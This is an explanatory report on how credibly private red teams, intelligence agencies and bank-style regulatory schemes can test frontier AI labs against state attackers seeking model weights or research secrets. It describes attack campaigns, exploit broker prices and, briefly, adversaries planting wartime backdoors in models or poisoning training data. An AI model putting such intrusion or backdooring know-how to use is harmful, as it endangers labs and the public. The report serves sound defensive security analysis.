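# Who Can Credibly Test AI Lab Security Against Nation-State Attackers

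## What a nation-state-grade attack on an AI lab is, and what makes a test of it credible

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable AI models. An intruder could steal mostly information from it, including the finished models and the knowledge of how to build them. In a security test, someone authorised by the lab or a government tries to reach that information, or checks the measures that guard it, and reports their assessment. Companies of all kinds buy such tests, usually to protect themselves against criminals. Frontier labs must also consider attacks by states' intelligence services and military hacking units, which few organisations could imitate at full strength.

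Much of the vocabulary for the problem comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by RAND (2024), a US non-profit research organisation. The report sorts attackers into five classes, defines a security level for resisting each class, and lists 38 techniques that could help attackers steal a model.

### What a state would want from a lab

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them has the model. Nearly everything a lab spends goes into producing them. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and later models have cost more. A thief avoids that expense and needs only the model's architecture (its structure before training) and computing power to run it. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights, and in 2024 the computing power cost less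 than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words).

A lab cannot regain control of stolen weights, because the copy runs on the thief's machines, where the lab cannot switch it off, monitor its use or stop further copying. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Because a single theft is enough to lose control of a model permanently, a lab has to find the weakness before a thief does.

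Attackers can also steal a lab's research methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel on research secrets, reports that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A stolen model can be used immediately, while a stolen training method is worth little to a buyer without chips, data and engineers. But a state that has all of these can apply the method to every model it trains afterwards. Methods are also harder to guard than weights. Frontier weights run to terabytes, and a lab can watch for a transfer that large, but a researcher can give away a method in a few sentences of conversation.

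A state might also want to alter a model rather than steal it. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists malicious modification and sabotage alongside theft, and gives the example of a foreign adversary that plants backdoors for use in wartime. Such a backdoor would not hurt the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little commercial reason to look for it. The 2024 list of techniques covers only theft and leaves out, for instance, the poisoning of training data, so a tester who used only that list could pass a lab whose model an attacker had already altered. A later design, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, covers the integrity of weights as well as their secrecy.

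### Five classes of attacker

RAND ranks attackers by "operational capacity", from OC1 to OC5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions unchanged.

| Class | Kind of operation | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempt | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
| OC2 | Professional, opportunistic | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
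| OC3 | Crime syndicate, or an insider | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; an insider has fewer resources but real access |
| OC4 | Standard operation by a leading cyber-capable institution | 100, in hacking, human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications |
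| OC5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

A nation-state-grade attacker is one of class OC4 or OC5. The top cyber-capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. OC5 covers only the handful of operations that the most capable states care about most, and the budget per person is ten times higher. A lab's security problem therefore depends on how high it ranks among a major power's targets.

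An operation belongs to a class if it is comparable to what the stated number of people could do with the stated budget, however many people actually carry it out. Nevo expects AI models to empower attackers with fewer resources, so an operation of OC4 strength may eventually need far fewer than 100 people. The budgets cover a single operation, and a state that already owns a stock of software flaws and taps on communication lines pays little extra to use them again. So a lab that gave its testers $10 million and a year would not get an OC4 attack.

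A system at a given security level, from SL1 to SL5, can likely thwart attackers of the matching class, except that an SL5 system "could plausibly" be claimed to thwart only most top-priority operations. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 out of reach, and Nevo likewise found no existing facility that could both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against such an operation.

The scale is better supported at its lower levels than at its upper ones. It rests largely on interviews with 32 experts, who agreed much more about what OC1 to OC3 can do than about OC4 and OC5. They disagreed even more about defence. Some thought SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Public records of past attacks cannot settle these disagreements, because many of the national-security experts told RAND that the vast majority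 of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A realistic test would at least supply direct evidence about one lab.

### Three campaigns

RAND sorts 38 attack vectors (its term for techniques) into nine categories. For a tester, these amount to three campaigns, each needing different staff and permissions.

Remote intrusion accounts for 20 of the 38. The attacker runs unauthorised code, steals credentials, breaks or bypasses the access-control system, or uses techniques specific to AI, such as reconstructing part of a model from its answers. Some of these attacks take few resources. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a software flaw on an employee's personal computer, for which the software's maker had published a patch more than two years earlier. Attacks that use zero-days take more resources. These are flaws for which the software's maker has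 no patch, usually because it does not know of them. RAND lists direct access to zero-days in bulk separately from finding and exploiting them individually.

Human recruitment accounts for five vectors: bribery or persuasion, extortion, placing a trained candidate in a job, pressure on the organisation through investors or partners, and access that the organisation's own leaders approve. A recruiter can hide that they work for a foreign state or that they want the weights. For example, they might befriend an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast and claim to have a plan to slow it down.

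The remaining 13 depend on the supply chain or physical access. They include compromising vendors, equipment, and code; planting devices; wiretapping; and reading signals that leak from hardware. A USB cable that cost $180 in 2024 can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The 13 also include armed break-ins and military takeover, which no tester will attempt.

Real operations mix the three kinds of campaign, as when a recruited employee plugs in the cable that lets a remote team onto the network. Strong defenses against one kind don't make up for weak defenses against another, since any of them may be enough to reach the weights. RAND's experts agreed fairly well about digital attacks but differed widely on physical, supply-chain and human ones. The 20 experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues gathered to consider research secrets consistently ranked human intelligence as the top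 threat. A test that covers only the network therefore leaves out the campaigns experts know least about, including the one they consider the greatest threat to research secrets.

### Audits, penetration tests and red teams

An assessor is any private or public body that tests a lab's security and reports a judgement. Suppose a lab allows only thirty employees to read its model weights. In a document audit, the assessor compares the rule, the list of names and the access logs with a standard. In a penetration test, specialists search an agreed set of systems, within a fixed time, for weaknesses that an intruder could exploit. Here they might try to read the weights from an account that is not on the list. A red team imitates a particular attacker pursuing a goal, usually without the defenders' knowledge. If the goal is to steal the weights, the team may ignore the list and target a forgotten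 backup copy.

An audit is a cheap way to find missing measures across a whole company, but the auditor does not learn whether the measures hold. Penetration testers find particular holes. A red team can also discover whether anybody notices the intrusion, and what they do about it. RAND's levels ask for more of each as they rise:

- at SL1, internal reviews at least once a year
- at SL2, mandatory external reviews
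- at SL3, continuing penetration tests, and a well-funded elite external red team with access to designs and code
- at SL4, testers with experience of intelligence agencies, and compliance with FedRAMP High, a US government standard for cloud services

RAND adds that its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. An auditor who confirmed every item under SL4 would not have shown that the lab can withstand an OC4 attack.

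A red team's failure to get in doesn't show that a lab could keep out a state, because a state can try repeatedly. RAND's feasibility estimates also refer to a single operation. If each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, a single red-team exercise would fail 95 per cent of the time, but the chance that at least one of 20 attempts would succeed is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

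Testing a lab's defences is also different from testing how well its models can hack, although people call both red-teaming. In the first, testers try to take model weights out of the lab, as RAND recommends at SL4. In the second, an evaluator gives a model a deliberately vulnerable server in a sealed practice network and records whether the model breaks in. This doesn't test the lab's own network, so a company could measure its models' hacking skill carefully and still protect the weights with only a weak password. The two kinds of result are related in one way, because the better a model is at hacking, the more a thief gains by stealing it.

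### Five conditions for a credible assessor

Outsiders can rely on a verdict about a lab's security against OC4 or OC5 attackers only if the assessor can imitate such an attacker, has legal authority to do so, is independent of anyone with a stake in the result, can keep the findings secure, and is free to report something outsiders can use.

Nevo argues that commercial penetration testing cannot replicate advanced state techniques. He wants the National Security Agency (the US signals-intelligence service), the military's Cyber Command and the CIA to lead quarterly "live-fire" exercises against strategically important AI systems. The exercises would use zero-days, physical intrusion and social engineering (tricking staff into giving access).

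Even the most permissive lawful test will be milder than a real attack by an OC4 or OC5 attacker, because these attackers have legal cover from their own state and a tester needs permission. The lab can consent to attacks on its own computers and offices, but it cannot consent on behalf of a cloud provider, a chip supplier or an employee's spouse, and no contract makes extortion lawful.

Independence is hard to find in such a small field. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a web page of the AI-security firm Irregular, the firm's chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the 2024 report. Of the 32 experts interviewed for it, 14 were senior staff of frontier AI companies and six were government national-security personnel. The people who shaped the standard therefore overlap with those who would test against it and those who would be tested. None of this shows bias, and it is hard to see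 who else could have supplied the knowledge.

Custody of the findings matters because a full account of how to steal a lab's weights is nearly as valuable to a hostile state as a foothold inside the lab, so the assessor becomes a target as soon as it starts writing. RAND names multiple US intelligence agencies among organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security.

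An assessor's freedom to report outside the lab matters because people other than the lab bear much of the risk. RAND proposed common security levels partly so that policymakers could discuss protection with labs, which cannot responsibly publish some details. If an assessor may speak only to the lab, the test leaves those policymakers no better informed.

Meeting one of these conditions often makes another harder to meet. A team that uses a secret zero-day in a test risks exposing it, along with every other operation that depends on the same flaw. An intelligence agency therefore has reason either to withhold its best tools, which makes the test fall short of OC5, or to use them and classify the results, which means outsiders may not learn the outcome.

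Authority and independence conflict in a similar way. The simplest way for an assessor to get authority is a contract with the lab, but the lab can then choose the scope, the dates and who reads the report. A law could let the assessor test without the lab's consent, but it would also tie the assessor to a government, which may want the lab's models for itself or prefer that some flaws stay unfixed.

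Test findings are safest when few people see them and the assessor publishes only whether the lab passed. But readers then can't tell how hard the test was. The assessor can add some facts at little risk: the class of attacker it imitated, the campaigns it tried, how long it had, and what the rules put off limits. Publishing the weaknesses it found is riskier, because outside experts would most want to check them but attackers would also find them the most valuable.

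## How private red teams compare with state hacking units

Commercial red teams are the outside attackers a frontier lab can find most easily, because it can hire them without any government's permission. They employ skilled hackers, some of whom used to work for states, and a contract authorizes them to attack the systems the lab owns. But they have less time, fewer people and narrower permission than a state hacking unit. A larger budget would make up part of the difference, but the rest comes from methods that the law forbids any private firm to use.

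The most detailed public rules for a demanding commercial test come from European banking. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), selected financial firms undergo threat-led penetration tests, which are red-team exercises despite the name. According to SureCloud, which sells compliance software, a bank repeats the test at least every three years. The testers attack live systems rather than a practice copy. The bank hires one firm to research its likely attackers and another to imitate their attacks. A test of an AI lab would follow much the same stages.

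### Planning and reconnaissance

The lab and the firm first agree on a goal, such as copying a harmless marker file stored beside the model weights. They also settle the dates, the forbidden methods and whom to call if a system breaks. In banking, the whole project takes 12 to 18 months, according to doratlpt.pages.dev, an unofficial guide to the DORA rules, but the active attack may last as little as 12 weeks.

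A state unit has no end date, so if one way in fails, it can wait until the lab changes its software or hires new staff, and then try again. A campaign against Ivanti Connect Secure, a remote-access product for companies, may show how early such units prepare. *Edge Under Siege*, an April 2026 analysis by the security company TrendAI, traces a China-linked group's digital certificate to two compromised machines. Those machines first appeared in July 2024, six months before the Ivanti flaw that the group exploited became public. TrendAI suggests that the group either had an earlier flaw that nobody else knew of or was already testing its equipment.

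During reconnaissance, a firm can study job advertisements, staff profiles and any systems the lab exposes to the internet. A state can also read private communications. According to The Century Foundation, an American think tank, the US National Security Agency (NSA), for example, can tap raw internet traffic outside the United States on the president's authority alone, with some exceptions. Third Way's *Restoring Trust between U.S. Companies and Their Government on Surveillance Issues* describes how American companies have also had to hand over data under surveillance orders.

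A foreign service targeting an American lab could not use those American powers, but it may have equivalents at home. It could learn from intercepted messages which suppliers the lab uses and which engineers administer its servers. The lab's defenders could not detect this, because none of it touches their network.

### Getting in

A red team's methods include phishing, other social engineering and attempts to enter buildings, according to Yogosha, a security-testing company. Testers also look for known flaws that the target has not patched. They may search for unknown flaws, called zero-days, but a team with 12 weeks cannot count on finding one in a well-maintained product and writing reliable code to exploit it. If the team cannot get in, the lab can give it an employee's account so that the test can continue from there, an approach called assumed breach.

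A state unit can start with a stock of zero-days. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reviews the zero-days that Google's threat-intelligence group tracked in 2025. Just over half of those it attributes to state espionage groups affected security appliances and edge devices, the firewalls, routers and gateways at the border of a company's network. Most edge devices do not run the detection software used on ordinary computers, so defenders may not see an intruder there.

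States can also steal information that helps them develop new exploits. In another 2025 campaign, which Google links to China, intruders sought technology companies' intellectual property, potentially including source code. They could search that code for unknown flaws in the companies' products and use those flaws to attack customers. A private tester preparing to attack a lab would commit a crime by stealing code from one of the lab's suppliers.

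State hackers also exploit publicly known flaws, and a good commercial team can match them at this. According to TrendAI, a patch for one serious Ivanti flaw was available from 11 February 2025, and the China-linked group began exploiting the flaw about a month later. TrendAI also examined material from a hacker's workstation after the material became public in August 2025. It thinks the owner was probably aligned with China, and it infers from the mix of custom and freely available tools that the owner had limited resources. A private firm could imitate that operator fairly well, but the operator is well below RAND's OC5.

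### Moving through the network and reporting

Once inside, the testers collect credentials and work towards the model weights, checking at each step that the next system falls within the contract. If the best route runs through the cloud provider's management systems, they have to stop. They must also avoid damage. Kroll, which sells such tests, notes that banks have to assess the risks beforehand and keep monitoring them during the exercise. A lab would want the same care during an expensive training run. A state unit may also be careful, to avoid being noticed, but it can accept damage to a supplier. It may also reach the lab's data through a cloud or telecommunications company it broke into years earlier.

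At the end of the exercise, the firm documents its route, removes its tools and writes a report. The DORA rules also require "purple teaming", in which attackers and defenders go through the attack together. A real attacker gives no such help, and the China-linked group in the Ivanti campaign used a tool that selectively deleted log entries. A state unit may also stay inside for years. The lab can learn from a 12-week exercise how soon its staff notice an active intruder, but much less about whether they would ever notice one who moves slowly.

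### The difference in effort

Five testers working full time for the 12 weeks of a bank-style test would work 2,400 hours, or about 1.3 person-years at 1,800 hours a year. The table's figures for attackers come from RAND's definitions, with "several months" taken as four months and "years" as two years.

| Effort | People | Time | Person-years | Multiple of the bank-style test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
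| Bank-style test | 5 (assumed) | 12 weeks | 1.3 | 1 |
| OC3 operation | 10 | 4 months | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| OC4 operation | 100 | 1 year | 100 | 75 |
| OC5 operation | 1,000 | 2 years | 2,000 | 1,500 |

A team of ten would halve every multiple and would still put in less work than a crime syndicate of class OC3.

Hiring a bigger firm helps only up to a point. Kroll says it performs more than 100,000 hours of security assessments a year, which is about 56 person-years across all its clients. Kroll would have to turn away every other client and spend almost two years on a single lab to match the effort of one OC4 operation. States have far larger workforces. RAND cites a remark by then FBI director Christopher Wray implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers. It also cites a US Defense Department budget of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020.

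Prices for serious engagements are hard to establish. The unofficial DORA guide found no published prices and advises banks to budget for a multiple of the price of an ordinary penetration test. The EU's financial supervisory authorities (ESAs, 2023) put off an in-depth cost-benefit analysis when they consulted on the rules, because they wanted to hear from the industry first. At an assumed $300 an hour, the test in the table would cost $720,000. The budget RAND assigns to an OC4 operation is about 14 times that, and the budget for an OC5 operation is about 1,400 times.

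RAND's OC4 budget understates what a lab would pay to imitate such an attacker. The budget is $10 million for 100 people over a year, or $100,000 each, which suits a state that pays government salaries and already owns its infrastructure. A private red team charging $300 an hour would cost $54 million for the same 100 person-years, more than five times the attacker's budget.

Hours are only a rough measure of ability. Five excellent hackers may find a hole that a hundred mediocre ones overlook, and RAND's hundred include recruiters and people who carry out physical operations. Still, a 75-to-1 ratio in hours makes it hard to treat a red team's failure to get in as evidence that a lab could keep out an OC4 attacker, and especially an OC5 one.

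### What money could buy

A richer contract buys more hours and better people, at least until the supply of good testers runs out. It may also buy exploits. Brokers purchase these from researchers and resell them without telling the software's maker about the flaw. TrendAI collected several brokers' public price lists, among them that of Crowdfense, a company based in the United Arab Emirates. Some of the payments that Crowdfense advertised to researchers were:

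| What the exploit gives control of | Advertised payment |
|---|---|
| A Cisco, Fortinet or Citrix border device | $100,000 |
| A Microsoft Exchange mail server | $250,000 |
| A VMware or Microsoft host, starting from a virtual machine on it | $500,000 |
| A desktop computer, through the Chrome browser | $1.5 million |
| An iPhone, without any action by its owner | $5 million to $7 million |

A frontier lab could afford one exploit for each of the first four rows. Together they would cost $2.35 million, nearly a quarter of an OC4 budget and about 0.2 per cent of an OC5 budget. The cheapest row covers the border devices that state groups favour, and TrendAI argues that such exploits are underpriced for the access they give.

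Phone exploits can sell for much more. SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits* reports that Crowdfense offered up to $9 million for a text-message exploit that needs no click. SecurityWeek also reports that Operation Zero, a Russian broker, has advertised bounties of $20 million. These are offers to sellers, and the end buyer may pay more. Prices in China have become harder to estimate because regulatory changes have removed most open buying programmes from public view.

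A testing firm with enough money might also find that nobody will sell to it. Brokers usually resell to government agencies and their contractors, according to 9to5Mac. The American company Exodus Intelligence sells its exploits by subscription. Carahsoft's *Exodus Intelligence Solutions for the Public Sector*, a listing for government customers, offers at least 50 reports a year on exclusive zero-days, with exploits included. It also lists continuous testing and updates, since an exploit can stop working whenever the software changes. A lab that bought four exploits would have one attempt at each product, while a state can keep spares and replace exploits that its targets patch against.

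Labs can instead pay for flaws to get them fixed. TrendAI's Zero Day Initiative buys flaws and reports them to the makers, and at a 2024 hacking contest it offered $150,000 to $250,000 for an escape from a VMware virtual machine. Once the maker knows of a flaw and has issued a patch, every user of the product is safer, including the lab, but the flaw is no longer a zero-day. Paying for it would therefore improve the lab's defences without making its tests more like a state attack.

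RAND's experts scored eight of its 38 attack techniques as probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 attackers but feasible for OC4 or OC5. That leaves most of the list open to less capable attackers, which gives some idea of how much these purchases could achieve. But RAND asked the experts to imagine an average technology company with SL1 defences. The eight state-level techniques would matter more against a lab that had closed the easy routes. The experts also disagreed sharply about direct access to zero-days in bulk, one of the advantages that money might buy.

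### What the law closes to any private firm

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. The statute does not define "without authorization". In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court adopted a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry, under which a person either can or cannot access a system, or a particular part of it. Permission to enter one part therefore does not cover the others. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is more explicit. Access is unauthorised unless the person is entitled to control that access or has consent from somebody who is.

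A lab can give that consent for its own servers and for the accounts and data it keeps with a cloud provider. It does not control the provider's management network, the physical machines it shares with other customers, or those customers' data. Nor does it control the systems of the company that hosts its code or the carrier that connects its offices. Even if the lab signed a contract permitting an attack on any of these, the testers would still be breaking in without the owner's consent.

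Buying an exploit doesn't always help. A lab that owns its machines can let testers use a $500,000 exploit for escaping a virtual machine against them. But if the lab rents space in a cloud, the same exploit takes the testers into the provider's machine, where the lab has no right to send them.

Suppliers can also consent to being tested. Yogosha explains that under DORA, a bank that includes a supplier's services in a test must take steps to ensure that the supplier takes part. An AI lab could negotiate the same participation from its cloud provider, its carrier and its other suppliers, but any of them could refuse or allow only a mild test. With each agreement, more people also learn that a test is coming, whereas a real attacker warns nobody and picks whichever supplier is weakest.

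Both countries also make it a crime to blackmail someone or to intercept communications in transit without consent or legal authority. A lab may watch traffic on its own network, but a carrier's cable carries the messages of thousands of other people.

The law treats states differently from private firms. The American statute expressly exempts lawfully authorised investigative, protective or intelligence activity by US agencies, and British agencies can obtain warrants to interfere with equipment and intercept communications. A private firm could benefit from those powers only by working for an agency, which would make the test a government operation. A Chinese or Russian unit that attacks an American lab has no exemption under American law, but its own government sent it and is unlikely to hand its members over for trial. RAND adds that labs have a much harder task in countries whose own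 intelligence services use state power at home, because local law may also permit the attack.

### Do some private hackers already match states?

Defenders of private testing can reply that the comparison so far is out of date. Former state operators now work for security companies, and spyware makers sell governments tools that those governments might struggle to build themselves. Figures for 2025 partly support this reply. Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days exploited that year, against 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. They could attribute 42 of the 90. Spyware makers definitely or probably accounted for 18 and state espionage groups for 15, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows*. Financially motivated criminals accounted for the other nine. Google had never before attributed more zero-days to spyware makers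 than to states' own groups.

Private companies and state hackers also use some of the same tools. *The Proliferation of DarkSword*, a forum post quoting Google's analysts, describes a set of exploits that takes complete control of an iPhone. Since at least November 2025, several spyware vendors and suspected state attackers have used it in separate campaigns against targets in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine.

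The vendors' lead of 18 to 15 over states is weak evidence that they have caught up. Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states* lists 15 firm attributions to vendors and 12 to states, including seven to China. Google could not say who was behind 48 of the 90 zero-days, and its figures cover only exploits that somebody detected and disclosed, so they would miss those of an intelligence service good enough to avoid detection.

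Vendors concentrate on phones and browsers, which contain the private messages their customers want to read, while state espionage groups put more of their effort into the border devices of corporate networks. Model weights sit on servers in data centres, so skill at attacking border devices is more directly relevant to a lab, although an engineer's phone might provide a way in.

A spyware company's success also depends on its government customer, which often chooses the target, runs the operation and supplies the legal cover. If the company worked for a lab instead, it would still have its exploits but would lose that cover and need permission like any other tester. The lab would also have reason to hesitate, because it would be showing its weaknesses to a firm that sells governments ways to break into people's devices.

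Former state operators are more attractive testers because they know how an intelligence service plans an operation and may recognise a weakness that a tester with a purely commercial background would overlook. However, they cannot lawfully take their old employer's exploits or wiretaps with them, and what they learned there becomes outdated. A well-paid team of former operators could plausibly match the technical skill of an OC4 unit's hackers on systems that the lab owns. It would lack a state's access to other companies' networks, and it has no way to acquire the secret, up-to-date expertise that distinguishes OC5.

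### Who tests the labs, and against which attackers

Irregular is among the few companies that specialise in frontier labs. It was called Pattern Labs when its chief executive co-wrote RAND's 2024 report. TechCrunch reported in September 2025 that it had raised $80 million in a round led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. Its customers include OpenAI and Anthropic, but much of its published work for them measures how well their models can hack rather than how well the labs are defended.

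Testing firms are usually paid by the companies they test, and there are only a handful of frontier AI labs. A firm that specialises in these labs could lose a large share of its business by embarrassing one of them, whereas a firm that tests banks could replace a lost client more easily. The specialist therefore has a financial reason to accept a narrow scope or word a bad result gently, though that doesn't mean any particular firm does so.

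The same small circle is writing the standard for the highest level of protection. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of rules meant to let labs reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its acknowledged contributors include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief, Irregular's chief technology officer and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, although being listed does not imply agreement with everything in the draft. For buildings, the draft adapts the US intelligence community's standard for rooms that hold secrets, and the lab's own chief security officer or site security manager would accredit those rooms.

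Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private methods may fall short. They describe their scheme for vetting staff as the closest the private sector can come to government security clearance, and they leave open whether it is strong enough for SL5. A commercial red team raises the same problem, because its members would learn how to reach the weights and no private employer can vet them as a government would.

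Labs have said in general terms that outsiders should check their security. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 listed regular validation by third-party auditors among its security controls. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, since superseded, went further and called for periodic, broad, independent testing by expert red-teamers for models that needed its third tier of protection. Neither document committed its lab to publishing the findings.

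The attackers that a lab plans for matter as much as the testing. The third tier of Anthropic's May 2025 policy did not cover state programmes that specifically targeted the company, insiders whom a state had compromised, or "sophisticated" insiders, roughly those with standing access to systems that handle the weights. A red team could have tested Anthropic faithfully against that tier without simulating an attacker with a nation-state's capabilities.

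Another developer set a lower bar. Its framework, examined in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), called for protection "generally aligned with RAND SL 2" at each of its thresholds for dangerous misuse. That benchmark covers neither crime syndicates nor states. The evaluation gave the framework only 50 per cent on this criterion, partly because RAND's claim that such a system can "likely" thwart the attacker does not state a probability.

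Actual defences may be better or worse than these documents suggest. In a May 2025 talk, Thiergart (2025, *Security*) placed most frontier labs between the end of SL2 and a solid SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4 and some much further behind. She stressed that this was her own estimate, since labs do not publish such information. If she was right, an ordinary commercial red team could have found serious holes at many labs that year, and hiring a state-grade attacker for the same job would have been wasteful. The private firms' limits matter more once a lab has fixed those holes and claims SL4 or SL5. For those levels, Thiergart suggested that policymakers support labs with funding and with red-teaming by the intelligence community.

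## Methods that let a weaker tester stand in for a stronger attacker

Testers who lack a state's time, money or legal powers can skip part of an attack if someone gives them what a state would have gained from that part. For example, a state might spend a year getting into one engineer's laptop, but a lab can give its testers that laptop at the start, so they can spend their 12 weeks finding out what an attacker could reach from it.

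Bank regulators already allow this kind of help, which they call a leg-up. The British rules are in the Bank of England's *CBEST implementation guide*, and the European Union's are in the European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025).

### What a lab can hand over

In an assumed breach test, the lab gives the testers initial access, such as an employee's account, a laptop on the office network or a login to one server. The testers find out whether the network confines an intruder to one area, whether the account can open more than its owner needs, and whether anybody notices them. They don't learn how hard it would have been for an attacker to get that access.

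The result depends heavily on where the foothold is. Starting from a recruitment department account is much harder than starting from one that administers the training cluster (the machines on which the lab trains its models), so readers of the test report need to know which one the testers had. The ECB expects a log of every leg-up and advises against leg-ups that hand over the target itself or switch off security controls.

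A lab can also give its testers source code, network diagrams and lists of suppliers, which saves them months of reconnaissance. They can then judge how many weaknesses a well-informed attacker would find. The ECB calls this a "grey box" approach. It lets the bank being tested decide how much to reveal, provided that an advanced attacker with more time could have learned the same things. In the ECB's experience, banks that reveal more gain more from the test.

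Full access to the code does not show whether a state could have stolen it, or whether the lab's staff would notice an intruder exploiting a flaw in it. There is also too much code to read, as Nevo notes that a leading lab's codebase can run to billions of lines. He proposes that a centre within the NSA teach labs better ways to analyse source code and compiled programs. Compiled programs matter because companies often buy software without its source code.

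A zero-day is harder to hand over because the lab doesn't have one, but a referee (whoever oversees the test for the lab or a regulator) can pretend that one exists. Suppose the testers reach the lab's firewall and find no known flaw in it. They tell the referee that a state would use a zero-day here, and the referee gives them the control of the firewall that the flaw would have provided. This avoids paying a broker $100,000 for a real zero-day or exposing one that an intelligence agency wants to keep.

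CBEST contains a near precedent. If the researchers who prepare a test discover a major security hole in the bank, they must report it immediately, and the bank is free to fix it. The testers can still simulate the hole later, so they lose nothing by reporting it.

A simulated zero-day measures how much protection remains after one product has failed. The referee could grant several in turn and count how many the testers needed to reach the weights. If one is enough, the lab depends on a single supplier's code. A lab that still keeps the testers from the weights after four is much better protected. The count doesn't measure how likely a state is to have exploits for those particular flaws. It also doesn't show whether the lab's monitoring would have caught a real exploit, because none was run.

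This method avoids part of the legal problem with cloud providers, because the lab can give testers full control of its own virtual machines in the cloud. That is much of what a state would get by breaking into the provider's host machine. But the method would need an exception to the ECB's advice against disabling security controls, since anyone who controls a firewall can turn off its filtering.

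Testers can be given insider credentials to simulate a recruited or rogue employee. Under CBEST, the bank and the testers agree on the type of account, its privileges and what the imaginary insider would know about the business. The Bank of England suggests involving real staff and using real user profiles and live devices, partly to lower the risk that the security team detects the simulation. Nevo wants government red teams to run such tests on AI systems.

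At a lab, the testers might log in as one of the few employees allowed to read the weights and try to copy them out of the building. They would learn whether one person can do this alone and whether a large download raises an alarm, but not whether a foreign service could have recruited that employee or whether colleagues would have become suspicious beforehand.

### How regulators test banks

CBEST has run since 2014, and British regulators choose most of the firms that take part. The EU has a very similar scheme, TIBER-EU. Authorities can adopt it voluntarily, but the ECB also uses it for the tests that DORA requires of significant banks, as A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025) explains.

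| | CBEST | TIBER-EU |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the threat scenarios | A threat-intelligence company accredited by the Bank of England | A threat-intelligence provider; the bank's test leader selects at least three of its scenarios |
| Who attacks | An accredited penetration-testing company | A team of red-team testers |
| Who knows | A small control group at the bank, the hired companies and the regulator | A small control team at the bank, the providers and the authority |
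| How long the attack lasts | About 14 weeks, including planning and review | At least 12 weeks |
| How it closes | A review workshop and a repair plan, which the regulator then follows for 6 to 12 months or longer | Reports from attackers and defenders, joint exercises, a repair plan and a signed attestation |

The scenario writers first research the bank as an attacker would, looking for leaked passwords, exposed servers and details that staff have posted online. They match what they find to groups that might attack the bank, and write a scenario for each group with a motive, a target and a method. TIBER-EU requires the scenarios to cover information theft, data corruption and service disruption. One of the three selected scenarios may be a "scenario-X", which can use methods not yet seen in a real attack.

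The Bank of England recommends using a code name for the project to keep the test secret from the defenders at the bank being tested. It also delays the assessment of that bank's threat-intelligence staff until after the attack, because the questions might reveal the test. If the defenders catch the testers anyway, the ECB lets the bank propose a way to continue in secret. As a last resort, the testers and defenders can continue together in a limited exercise.

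Under TIBER-EU, the authority's test manager must approve each leg-up a bank gives its testers, and under CBEST the bank should agree each one with the regulator. This prevents a bank from secretly guiding its testers towards a harmless part of the network.

CBEST has other protections against a bank that wants a flattering result. The testing companies must tell the regulator if they suspect that the bank has narrowed the scope to exclude weak systems, warned its security team about the test, or pressed the testers to soften their findings. The regulator can also ask for both the draft and final reports to see what changed.

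Closing a TIBER-EU test takes months. The attackers deliver their report within four weeks, and by the tenth week the defenders have compared it with their own logs. The two teams replay the attack step by step, then discuss other routes it might have taken. Under both schemes, the testers also say what else they could have achieved with more time and resources. Their answer is only an opinion, but it is the only part of the exercise that covers a stronger attacker than the one the bank hired.

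Neither scheme is pass-or-fail. A TIBER-EU attestation confirms that the test followed the rules, so a bank could earn one even if the testers reached every target. British regulators also publish anonymised lessons from CBEST tests each year (Bank of England, 2024).

### What would carry over to an AI lab

The ECB's framework is open to sectors other than finance, so a European authority could adopt it for AI labs. Its required scenarios carry over easily to a lab, where testers could try to steal the weights, alter a model or its training data, and show that they could halt a training run. The secrecy, the shared control of leg-ups and the duty to report manipulation would suit a lab as well as a bank. But most of these protections depend on a regulator. A lab that commissioned the same test privately would have nobody to approve its leg-ups or receive its testers' complaints.

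Scenarios would be harder to write for an AI lab than for a bank. Both schemes base them on attacks known to researchers, and the Bank of England wants them to focus on probable attacks rather than theoretically possible ones. This works for banks because they suffer many documented attacks. But experts told RAND that most top-level state operations never become public, so a commercial researcher working from known cases would tend to describe weaker attackers than OC5. A lab would need more than one scenario-X, or help from an intelligence agency.

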